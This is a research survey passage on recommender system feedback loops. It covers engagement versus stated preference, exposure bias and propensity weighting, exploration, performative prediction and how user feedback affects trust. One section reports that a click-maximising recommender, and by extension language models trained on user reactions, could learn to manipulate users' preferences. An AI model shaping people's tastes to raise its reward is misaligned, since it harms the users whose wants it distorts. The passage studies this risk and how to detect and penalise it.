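In a claims tool, giving weight to users' reactions can reduce the number of correct results. For example, a tool might score each claim by adding the probability of fraud to the probability that a caseworker will open it, with equal weights. Claims of type C have a 0.30 chance of being fraudulent and a 0.60 chance of being opened, so they score 0.90. Claims of type D, which are quick to read, have chances of 0.15 and 0.90, so they score 1.05 and rank higher. But if fraud is as common among opened claims as among the rest, caseworkers would find 18 frauds when shown 100 claims of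 type C, and only 13 or 14 when shown 100 of type D. Readers who get more articles they like benefit by their own standard, but these caseworkers would open more claims and find less fraud.

### From a few survey answers to a prediction for everyone

To use satisfaction in the score, a platform must predict it for every user and candidate item, but most users never answer a survey. Platforms can train a model on the answers they have to make these predictions.

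1. The platform picks some users at random and asks them about an item they have just seen. If it asks one in a hundred of a million users, and a fifth of those reply, it gets 2,000 answers.
2. Developers pair each answer with what the platform already knows, such as the topic, how long the user spent on the item and what they usually read.
3. They train a model to predict the answer from this information.
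4. They run the model on all the candidate items for all the users, including those who have never seen a survey, and put its predictions into the weighted score. For a candidate that the user has not opened yet, the model has to work from past behaviour.
5. After the release, they survey a new random group to check whether people are in fact more satisfied.

Meta's reward model for heart reactions to a chat assistant's answers works on the same principle.

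The model inherits the faults of the 2,000 answers. If busy people ignore surveys, it learns the tastes of people with time to spare. It may also learn mainly that people who spend longer on an item tend to say they liked it, in which case the satisfaction term largely measures time spent. The surveys are most valuable where satisfaction and time spent differ, for example if people watch every clip of a celebrity quarrel to the end and then say it wasn't worth their time. A method that Milli had worked on earlier applies this idea by rewarding passive engagement only to the extent that it is consistent with, and helps to predict, what users say they want.

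Errors in these predictions also matter more as the weight on satisfaction grows. If article B's true chance of satisfying the reader is 0.45, not the predicted 0.70, its score with w at 1 should be 0.65, which is below A's 0.70. The developers wanted to favour satisfying articles, but because of the error they have promoted B when A should score higher on their formula.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

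Milli and colleagues tested whether a feed that maximises engagement gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm chose for each user, and covered the screen so the user couldn't read them in advance. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it, which emotions its author expressed and how the tweet made them feel. They answered further questions about tweets they considered political.

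The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The table gives some results in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers typically varied from one tweet to another. A positive number means the algorithm's tweets scored higher than the most recent ones.

| Answers about the tweets | Difference |
|---|---|
| I want to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
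| I want to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| The author is angry (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| The author is angry (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| It made me angry | +0.27 |
| It made me happy | +0.12 |
| It made me feel better about the other political side | −0.17 |

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the most recent tweets. Engagement and stated preference conflicted in politics, where the algorithm chose much angrier tweets that people wanted less. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so a team that looked only at time spent would have missed this conflict.

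The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, sad and anxious than those in the engagement-based feed, and made readers happier. They were also less partisan, but almost entirely because tweets from the other political side had dropped out. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who rank their own feeds may therefore see fewer insults but also fewer opposing views. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

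This third feed comes from an exploratory analysis, and it is a better guide to what people say they want than to what a platform could deliver. It used each user's actual answers, whereas a live system would have to predict most of them. It also drew from only about twenty tweets, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they read every tweet to answer questions about it, which people don't normally do when scrolling.

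The audit covers one moment, so it can't show lasting effects on people's opinions. Milli and colleagues cite a large field experiment that changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts during an election campaign. The experiment measured people's hostility towards the other political side between two weeks and three months after the start, and found no significant change. The two results are compatible, since a tweet can make someone think worse of the other side for a minute without changing how they feel a month later. Neither study examined what happens when a platform changes the rewards for everyone and authors start to write different posts.

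### Should developers go by what users do or by what they say?

Economists infer revealed preferences from what people do, while stated preferences are what people report. A platform that maximises engagement relies on revealed preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this can fail even if the platform aims only to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but with chips the host can't tell whether the guest loved them or was hoping that someone would take them away.

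They turn this into a mathematical model with two sides to each user. The reflective side knows what the user wants overall, and the impulsive side reaches for the next item. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
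- p is how "moreish" the content is, meaning the chance that the impulsive side goes on to another item whether or not the reflective side has had enough.

The user first spends 1/(1 − q) items on average getting something out of the session, and gains v − W from each. Then the reflective side has had enough, but the impulsive side carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs the user W. Adding the two phases gives

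average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second figure would be negative, the reflective side decides not to visit at all.

Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.9. With no moreish content, the average session is 10 items long and is worth 10 to the user. If the platform raises p to 0.8, sessions grow to 14 items and their value falls to 6. When p is 0.9, sessions last 19 items and are worth 1. Just above p = 0.91, the user quits, and the average length drops from 20 to zero. Engagement would have risen with every increase in p until the user left.

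Now suppose the platform leaves p at zero and finds content that holds the reflective side's interest for longer, raising q to 0.95. Sessions again last 20 items, but this time each session is worth 20 to the user. The platform can't tell from session length alone whether a user gains 20 or nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues do not treat moreish content as always bad, because content that appeals to the impulsive side may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If v in the example rises by 0.4 times p, the user is best off when p is 0.5, which makes a session worth 11. Engagement and value to the user rise together until p reaches 0.5, after which engagement keeps growing while the value falls.

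The model shows that such a failure is possible, not how often it happens. It also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, which a defender of revealed preference could dispute. Someone who watches silly videos all evening and tells a survey that they want more documentaries may be describing the person they would like to be. They at least gave up time to watch the videos, which they didn't have to do to say they wanted documentaries.

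There is evidence that people's explicit feedback is unreliable. Konstan and Terveen describe an early video recommender whose users rated the same videos twice, six weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.83, where 1 means perfect agreement. At a gym where a system chose music for everyone, people exaggerated their preferences to influence it. In *Interactive Modeling of Concept Drift and Errors in Relevance Feedback*, Kangasrääsiö, Chen and colleagues (2016) point out that people exploring a new topic are often unsure of their feedback, and that their interests change as they learn, so earlier feedback goes out of date. The researchers built a search tool that highlights past feedback that may need revising. Data on behaviour is also far more plentiful than explicit feedback, and in an early news recommender, the time people spent reading an article was a good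 substitute for their rating of it.

The case for stated preference is strongest where people know they have a problem with self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier, which is hard to explain if all their time on it reflected what they wanted. Behaviour also depends on the design of the product. Schnabel and colleagues compared film-browsing pages that opened details when the pointer passed over a poster to pages that required people to click a button, and the same interest in a film can leave a different record on each.

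In Milli's audit, the engagement-based algorithm chose political tweets that people wanted less than the most recent ones, which favours asking people what they want. But people who are asked may choose to hear mostly from those who agree with them, and the study can't show whether that would be good for them. A Facebook experiment discussed in the audit found the reverse pattern for race and religion, where ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate, and not only an impulse that engagement algorithms exploit.

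A platform can use different kinds of evidence for different types of content. A modest number of survey answers for each type could show whether users tend to regret long sessions or feel satisfied with them, and the platform could then rely on engagement only where they feel satisfied. Return visits look like a useful compromise because people often open an app more deliberately than they watch the next video, and some researchers have built recommenders that learn from these visits. In Kleinberg's model, however, users return whether their sessions are worth 10 or 1, so a visit shows only that the user expects to gain something.

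## What does repeated retraining do to the data and to the users?

Developers receive feedback only on items that the system has shown, whichever signal they optimise. This leads to exposure bias, in which the data over-represent the items that earlier versions showed, and the lack of a reaction to an item may mean only that nobody saw it. Self-selection among the users who respond adds further bias. Because each version affects the data used to train the next, a bias in one round can carry over into later ones.

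### Two articles and three update rules

Suppose a system shows one of two articles, A or B, at each of 1,000 visits. It shows A 900 times and gets 450 likes, and it shows B 100 times and gets 60 likes. Users like B more often when they see it, 60% of the time against 50% for A, but A has many more likes in total. If these rates never change, how often the system shows each article in the future depends on how the developers use likes to decide what to show.

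| Rule for the next round | A's share of showings at the start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All showings go to the article with the most likes | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Showings follow the square of each article's likes | 0.900 | 0.983 | 0.9995 |
| Showings follow each article's share of the likes | 0.900 | 0.882 | 0.862 |

If the article with the most likes gets every showing, A wins because it was shown more early on, and the system never collects another reaction to B. If showings are proportional to likes, B catches up slowly. Each update multiplies the ratio of A's showings to B's by 5/6, so B overtakes A after 13 updates. This takes longer if the developers count all likes since the start, in which case A still has 0.872 of the showings after two updates. If showings are proportional to the square of the likes, A's existing lead gets more weight and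 grows. Had the system started by showing both articles equally often, B would have won under all three rules.

### Correcting for exposure

Developers can correct for unequal exposure by dividing each like by the probability that the system would show the item, here 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. A's 450 likes become 500, and B's 60 become 600. These figures estimate how many of the 1,000 visitors would have liked each article if everyone had seen it, which recovers the rates of 0.50 and 0.60. Statisticians call this inverse propensity scoring, the propensity being the probability of a showing. For one item over n visits,

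estimated like rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ / pᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the system showed the item at visit i and 0 if it didn't, yᵢ is 1 if the user liked it and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the probability that the system would show it at that visit.

When every visitor has the same chance of seeing an article, dividing likes by showings gives the same answer as weighting. The weights matter when the system shows an article to some people more than to others. Suppose half of 1,000 visitors are cricket fans. The system shows a cricket article to 80% of the fans, 70% of whom like it, and to 10% of the others, 20% of whom like it. That makes 290 likes from 450 showings, a rate of 0.64. Weighting divides each group's likes by its chance of seeing the article, which gives 280/0.8 + 10/0.1 = 450 likes per 1,000 visitors. This is a rate of 0.45, the same as if everyone saw the article.

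The estimate is right on average only if four conditions hold. Every item must have some chance of reaching every kind of user. Developers must know these probabilities, which is easy if the system picks items at random and logs the probability of each, but hard if it always shows the top of a ranked list. No factor missing from the probabilities can affect both what a user sees and how she reacts. This condition fails if an editor promotes an article on the day everyone is talking about it. Finally, a user's reaction to one item must not depend on what else she has seen, which is doubtful if she is reading her tenth article about the same match.

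Even when these conditions hold, small probabilities make the estimate unstable. If r is the true like rate and p is constant, the standard error is √((r/p − r²)/n). This is about 0.017 for A and 0.075 for B, so the gap of 0.10 between them could easily be chance. If the system had shown B on only 1% of visits, each like would count as 100 and the standard error would be 0.24. Developers often cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it.

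### Why systems have to explore

Weighting users' reactions can't help an item that the system never shows, because that item has no reactions to weight. Developers therefore have to show some items whose appeal is uncertain, a practice called exploration.

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues at Google (2023) explain why ordinary A/B tests undervalue exploration. Users in the exploring group see more items that may not suit them, so their engagement often falls. Exploration also helps good but unknown items find an audience, but both groups share one catalogue, so the other group benefits too. The researchers therefore divided the catalogue as well as the users. For example, 5% of users explored 5% of the videos.

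Su and colleagues ran the test on a short-video platform that serves billions of people. One group's feed reserved some slots for new or rarely seen videos, and the other's did not. After three months, about 50% more videos in the exploring group had passed each of several high thresholds of positive reactions, from ten thousand to ten million, not counting reactions from the period of extra exposure. They also report that a larger pool of discoverable videos improves users' long-term experience, which they measured by the number of daily users whom a model predicted to be satisfied. The short-term loss of engagement can be small. *Online Matching* (2023) reports a 0.05% loss in overall engagement in a test that gave 6% of users' traffic a slice of a large pool of fresh videos.

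Exploration is more burdensome in a claims tool, because a caseworker may spend hours on a randomly chosen claim while an honest claimant waits. But it lets a department estimate how much fraud the score misses, which feedback on high-scoring claims alone cannot do. Suppose a department investigates the 1,000 highest-scoring of 10,000 claims and finds 300 frauds. It also investigates 180 of the other 9,000, picked at random, and finds 9. Each of the 9,000 had a 2% chance of selection, so the 9 frauds suggest about 450 among them. The score has therefore caught about 300 of 750 frauds, or 40%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only nine cases, and the 450 could easily be 200 or 850.

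### Do users become more alike?

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 users. In each round, ten new items arrive and every user picks one item, based on an imperfect estimate of how much they will like it and on how high the system ranks it. The paper compares four common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true tastes. It trains each method either once, after 50 rounds, or every round after the first ten.

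The researchers measured homogenisation by pairing each user with the user whose profile in the system was most similar, then dividing the number of items both had used by the number either had used. Two people who have each read ten articles, five of them the same, score 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should read some of the same things, so the researchers looked for overlap beyond what ideal recommendations produced.

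When the recommender was trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level of overlap. With repeated training, all four methods pushed the overlap beyond that level without making users enjoy their choices more. The users who benefited least from the recommendations had generally become the most like their neighbours. In a preliminary test, weighting the data reduced the extra overlap and made users better off, which suggests that exposure bias was at least part of the cause. The simulation holds tastes fixed, so users' behaviour converged without any change in their preferences.

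Chong and Abeliuk (2020), in *Quantifying the Effects of Recommendation Systems*, used real ratings from a joke website. They started with 500 users and added about 4,000 more, recommending one joke to each new user. They measured how unequally the system recommended jokes with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if it recommends every joke equally often and approaches 1 if it keeps recommending the same one. Giving each user the joke they had rated highest produced a value of about 0.4. Common recommendation methods generally produced higher values, and inequality grew faster when they retrained the model after every hundred users than when they trained it once.

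But the two conditions differed in more than retraining. If a user had no recorded rating for a recommended joke, the retrained system skipped to its next choice, whereas the system trained once did not. Skipping favours jokes that many people had rated, so we can't tell how much of the extra inequality came from retraining.

Recommenders also tend towards popularity bias, favouring items that are already popular, even for users with little interest in them. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, explain how a feedback loop can amplify this bias. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 ratings of films whose average popularity is 500, and the system recommends films whose average popularity is 600. If users accept 100 recommendations, the average in the data rises to about 509, and the next version is trained on that data.

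Researchers simulated repeated retraining using a million ratings that 6,040 people had given on MovieLens, a film recommendation website run for research. In each of 20 rounds, simulated users accepted some recommendations, which the researchers added to the users' profiles before retraining. All three algorithms they tried came to recommend more popular films on average. Women had supplied about a quarter of the original ratings. Their profiles drifted towards those of the whole, mostly male population, and moved further from their starting point than men's profiles did.

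Mansoury and colleagues stress that only the recorded tastes changed, and that people's real preferences may have stayed the same. The simulation's design also partly caused the drift. Simulated users chose films only by their position in the list, so someone who disliked action films was as likely as anyone else to accept one at the top. Real users reject some recommendations, and the next version can learn from those rejections.

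### Newer simulations disagree

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), the more often simulated online shoppers followed recommendations, the more varied each shopper's purchases became, but their combined purchases became more concentrated on a few items.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) examined this pattern over time in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They trained eight recommenders on real records from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm, then simulated two years with monthly retraining. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommendations instead of choosing alone, from 0 to 1.

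At the end of the two years, people who followed recommendations more often consumed a wider variety of items, clearly in music but only mildly in shopping. Within each simulation, however, individual variety fell over time. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually reduces individual variety and that a comparison at a single moment hides this.

The decline they report may have another explanation. It appears at every adoption rate they simulated, including zero, where nobody follows any recommendation. Simulated users who chose alone drew 40% of their options from what was popular with everyone and 40% from what they had often chosen before. These habits could narrow consumption without a recommender.

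Homogenisation also varied. In the Amazon simulations, three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the average overlap between users when adoption rose from none to full. With the Last.fm data, the largest increase was about 15%, and one recommender slightly reduced the overlap. The effect Chaney and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on the algorithm and the catalogue, not on retraining alone.

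### What happens on live platforms

None of these studies of homogenisation and popularity bias involved live users. Chaney et al. simulated both the users and the items. Mansoury et al. and Barlacchi et al. started from real records but simulated every later choice, while Chong and Abeliuk replayed old ratings. A survey, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), also reports that the evidence for feedback loops amplifying popularity bias is simulated.

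Researchers use simulations because platforms rarely share their data and the effects can take months to appear. A simulation can show that a mechanism would produce an effect, but not how strong the effect is among people who get bored, hear about things from friends and search for themselves. In some of the live experiments that Barlacchi and colleagues review, recommendations broadened what individuals chose while concentrating overall demand, and in others they reduced the variety of what people listened to.

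*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives more direct evidence of how a brief change in exposure affects a live system. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people to sleep, using short videos in which 28 celebrities reminded viewers that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, until one appeared in each user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

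The campaign backfired. During the week it ran, night-time use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for about six more weeks, and night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the boosted group's feeds was 3.9% higher in relative terms than in the other group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower.

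Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. In their account, the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and collected no evidence that would have corrected the mistake. They call such feedback self-censoring. The campaign supplied the missing evidence, and the system's recommendations changed. If this is right, ordinary retraining had left the system stuck with a wrong estimate of those users' interests, like the rule that never shows article B again.

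However, the platform randomised the reminders, not the retraining. The experiment gives strong evidence that the reminders changed both what people watched and what the system later showed them, but the role of retraining is inferred. Another possible explanation is that people got into the habit of staying up late and so sent the system different signals. The share of celebrity entertainment also rose by only 0.6% in the eight weeks, much less than the share of gaming, which doesn't fit well with an explanation based on hidden demand for celebrities. Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match between users and content, but the campaign was meant to get those users to put their phones away.

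### When predictions change what they predict

The example of articles A and B assumed that people's like rates never change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies "performative" predictions, whose use changes the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, fraudsters may respond to the bank-account score by opening new accounts.

Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once that model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for its error on a case z. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model:

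- A model θ* is **performatively stable** if it has the lowest average error on the data that its own use produces. That is, θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over θ, with z drawn from D(θ*). Retraining on those data gives back the same model.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model would have a lower average error once people had reacted to it. It minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) with z drawn from D(θ), so changing the model changes the data too.

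An example adapted from theirs shows how the two can differ. Half of a feed's readers lean towards cricket and, without the system's influence, would click on a cricket article 60% of the time. The other half lean away from it and would click 40% of the time. The system uses its predictions to decide how much cricket to show, which reinforces the difference between the groups. For every four percentage points a prediction is above or below 50%, the actual click rate moves one point further in that direction.

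The first model predicts rates of 60% and 40%. Once it is in use, the rates become 62.5% and 37.5%. Developers retrain the model to match, and the rates move to 63.1% and 36.9%. The process settles at 63.3% and 36.7%, where the predictions match the rates exactly. This stable model has an average squared error of 0.2322.

A model that predicted click rates of 70% and 30% would be wrong, because the actual rates would be 65% and 35%. Yet its average squared error would be 0.2300, the lowest possible, because its predictions would make readers' behaviour more extreme, and people who nearly always or nearly never click are easier to predict. Repeated retraining would not find this model, but developers who looked for the lowest error after deployment would. The model is "optimal" only in its error, and neither it nor the one that retraining finds is necessarily good for readers.

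Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex and people react weakly enough to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. If people react more strongly, retraining may never settle. In the cricket example, it would not settle if each one-point change in the prediction moved the click rate by more than a point, at least until the rates reached 0% or 100%.

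Some designers deliberately aim for stability. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) describes an earlier method that looks for a fixed point at which recommendations no longer change users' preferences. In the example, the team's figures level off because the system has changed the readers and then learned to predict the result. A team that sees this might mistake it for a sign that the model has learned what its users are like.

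### Can a recommender change what people want?

Click rates can change without any change in taste, for instance because an item has moved up the page. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model changes in interest itself. They call a loop degenerate if a user's interest in an item can drift arbitrarily far from where it started. In the simplest version, interest μ changes each time the system shows the item:

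μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

When b is 0 and interest starts at 1, a k of 0.1 means that exposure reinforces interest, which reaches 2.6 after ten showings and keeps growing. If k is −0.1, the user tires of the item, and interest falls to 0.35 after ten showings and approaches zero. Much therefore depends on the sign of k, which researchers would have to measure in people.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user whose interest in some items grew after clicking on them. The system showed five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 rounds. Unless it chose at random, it soon showed mainly the five items for which clicks increased interest the most. This happened faster when the system had more accurate information about the user's interests. The best protection was to keep showing items at random while adding new ones at a steady rate.

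Exploration can correct a system's mistaken view of a user's tastes, but it can also find items that the user has trouble resisting. When the researchers added a little randomness to a system that already had accurate knowledge of the user's interests, the drift became faster, because showing items at random uncovered some that were even more reinforcing.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interest directly and that their model treats users and items as independent of one another. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* criticises the independence assumption because many recommenders rely on what similar people liked.

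In this model the system changes people's interests as a side effect. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) considers systems that have an incentive to change them. Suppose a reader gets one article a day and clicks on half of them when they are varied, which makes 50 clicks in 100 days. If the system instead shows her angry political articles, she clicks on only 30% for the first 20 days, but then acquires a taste for them and clicks on 80% for the remaining 80 days, which makes 6 + 64 = 70 clicks. A system trained to maximise clicks over the whole period could therefore learn to change her taste, while one trained to win the next click would stay with the varied articles. Researchers have also studied this risk in language models trained on users' reactions.

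If the feed has changed what the reader wants, her satisfaction is a less reliable standard for judging it, because her approval now depends on preferences that the feed helped to create. The claims tool is less exposed to this problem. Caseworkers may come to suspect the same kinds of claims that the tool flags, but their suspicion doesn't change whether a claim is fraudulent.

Carroll and colleagues propose that developers check for such shifts before they release a system:

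1. Train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences change in response to what they see.
2. Use it to estimate how a new recommender would change those preferences.
3. Compare the result with shifts that the developers consider safe, such as the way preferences would develop without interference from the system.
4. Penalise the recommender in training for going beyond the safe range.

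In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement. Applying the method to real users would be harder. The prediction model has to learn from logs that contain exposure bias, and it must estimate the effects of feeds that nobody has received. Developers also have to decide which preference shifts are safe, and people disagree about that. For example, a recommender that introduces someone to opera also shifts their preferences, and they may be glad of it.

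The evidence that recommenders change what real people want is much weaker than one might expect from these models. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of MovieLens records in which the variety of films that people were offered and chose narrowed over time, but one can't separate the system's influence from people's own habits using records alone. They also cite a study of Facebook in which users' choices did more than the algorithm to limit the political views they encountered. The Facebook and Instagram ranking experiment found no significant change in political hostility.

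The sleep-reminder experiment found changes in behaviour that lasted about two months, but the users' feeds had changed too. To find out whether their tastes had changed, the platform would have had to give both groups the same feed again and see whether they still chose differently.

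## Does giving feedback make people trust a system more?

Giving feedback can change what a user thinks of a system, even if nobody retrains the model on that feedback. Equal Experts advises developers to put a feedback button next to each result, and assumes that this will improve users' opinion of the system. Experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because some measured whether people used a system and others measured what people said they thought of it.

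### Having a voice

Research on how groups make decisions supports the idea that feedback builds trust. Psychologists who study procedural justice, the fairness of how decisions are made, have often found that people think a procedure is fairer if they had a chance to state their opinion. They call this the voice effect.

In a 1995 experiment with real management teams, Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza studied the effects of a leader considering members' input and of members influencing the decision. Both affected how fair members thought the procedure was, how committed they felt to the decision and how much they trusted the leader. Perceived fairness accounted for part of the effect on trust. According to Honeycutt and colleagues, who review this research, people trusted the decision-maker less if their input was ignored.

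The effect also depends on how much power the other side has over the person giving feedback. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007), in *Procedural justice in authority relations*, suggest that people whose outcomes depend heavily on an authority assume that it may not consider their views. In two experiments, having a voice made less difference to how these people judged the procedure. If the same is true of software, a feedback button would raise trust less for a caseworker who has to use the claims tool than for a listener who can switch to another music service.

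### Being able to adjust a forecast

People often refuse to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than theirs. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts.

In the first experiment, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test. They had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model used the same nine facts, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants had to choose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose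 it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Adjusting forecasts by up to 2 percentiles could have cut the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, even if people had always adjusted in the right direction. Those who chose the model under this rule changed its forecasts by just 1.33 percentiles on average, so they seem to have cared more about having some control than about having a lot.

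In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who couldn't, mainly because more of them used the model. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made an algorithm's forecasts worse. A tight limit on adjustments may therefore work best, because it encourages people to use the model without letting them make its forecasts much worse.

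People can choose a model without trusting it. Someone who thinks she can improve on a model has good reason to prefer an adjustable one, because she can always leave its forecasts alone. The third experiment is more informative about attitudes. In that experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Even after learning that the forecasts contained errors, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again.

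However, these people were changing forecasts that counted towards their own pay, and the model did not learn from their changes, so this was not a feedback loop. For a caseworker, being able to overrule a fraud score today is different from being able to mark it as wrong and hope that next month's version is better.

Participants also benefited from using this model, because it was more accurate than they were. The experiments don't show whether they would have been warier of an inaccurate one. In a supplementary experiment, people were also more willing to use forecasts made by an earlier participant, a non-expert, if they could modify them. This suggests that the appeal of an adjustable forecast doesn't depend much on the forecaster's expertise.

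### Correcting a face detector

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) expected something like the voice effect. They thought people would trust a system more if it improved after their corrections, and less if it didn't.

The researchers showed 153 crowdworkers 90 photographs, in three rounds of 30, with boxes drawn around the faces that a detector had supposedly found. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes themselves so that they could control the errors, which were either boxes around things that weren't faces or faces without a box. Everyone saw 18 errors in total, but accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% over the three rounds for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

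One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time for a fake update. The other group only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

After each round, participants estimated the detector's accuracy. At the end, they rated their agreement with three statements about trust, for example that the system performed reliably. People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less (F(1,147) = 7.61) and thought it less accurate (F(1,147) = 6.99). F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and values this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. The effects were modest. The kind of feedback accounted for about 5% of the variation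 in trust and 3.5% in the accuracy estimates. Honeycutt and colleagues found no sign that either effect depended on whether the detector improved.

They suggest that correcting errors makes them easier to remember. Suppose it takes 3 seconds to approve a correct photograph and 15 seconds to repair a wrong one. Someone who repairs all 18 errors spends 270 seconds on them and 216 seconds on the other 72 photographs, so the errors take 56% of the time but make up 20% of the photographs. Someone who only marks photographs as right or wrong, at 3 seconds each, spends 20% of the time on errors. People may also have resented the extra work.

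The two groups differed in more than the corrections. Only the correcting group heard that the system would learn and had to sit through the pauses. Either difference could have lowered trust, for instance by raising expectations that the detector didn't meet. The other group also gave feedback, though of a simpler kind, so the experiment compares two ways of giving feedback. It can't show whether people who give feedback trust a system less than people who just use it.

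### The 2026 follow-up

In a July 2026 manuscript, Honeycutt and colleagues report three further experiments. The first uses the same photographs and separates the effect of making corrections from the effect of being told that the system will learn. Some people corrected boxes, while others only marked photographs as right or wrong. Within each group, the researchers told half the people that the system would update, and gave only them the 45-second pauses. The system's accuracy was 80% in every round.

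This experiment had 107 participants, but two of its four groups came from the 2020 experiment. The researchers reused the data from people who made corrections and expected updates, and from people who did neither, and recruited new participants only for the other two combinations. The experiment is therefore not an independent replication, because any chance difference between the 2020 groups would also appear in the new results.

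Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that giving feedback on a task with right answers lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. That describes their 2020 results. The first of the new experiments could not test whether improvement mattered, because the system's accuracy never changed, and the experiment's other results are weaker than the abstract suggests.

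| Effect of correcting boxes on … | 2020 experiment (153 people) | First 2026 experiment (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Lower, F(1,147) = 7.61 | No significant effect |
| Perceived accuracy | Lower, F(1,147) = 6.99 | F(1,103) = 3.71, given as p = 0.050 and called not significant |
| Perceived change over the rounds | No significant effect | More negative, F(1,103) = 3.95 |

The only statistically significant result in 2026 is on a measure that showed no effect in 2020, and it is marginal. Its F value of 3.95 gives a p just under 0.05, the usual limit for significance, while 3.71 gives about 0.057. These results are too close to treat differently, and both are weak evidence that people who make corrections rate a system's performance lower. The new experiment doesn't support the earlier finding on trust, but it doesn't refute it either, because with about 27 people in each group it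 could easily have missed a modest effect.

In the experiment, promising people that the system would update had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy (p = 0.676) or on trust. People who heard the promise only mildly believed it, giving an average of 4.71 out of 7 when asked whether the system correctly used their feedback. These findings make it less likely that the promise or the pauses produced the 2020 result, and they fit the idea that the work of making corrections produced it.

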